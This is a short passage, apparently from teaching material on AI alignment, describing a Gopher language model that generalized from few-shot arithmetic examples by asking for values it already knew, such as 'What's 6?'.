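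The Gopher example is also a useful second case because students may otherwise conclude that the problem is limited to small game-playing agents. It involves no game and no reinforcement learning. The researchers gave the model a prompt with ten worked examples of arithmetic expressions, each containing two unknown values that it had to request before answering. The model did well with one or three unknowns. When it only had to add 6 and 2, with no unknowns, it output the question "What's 6?" before answering.
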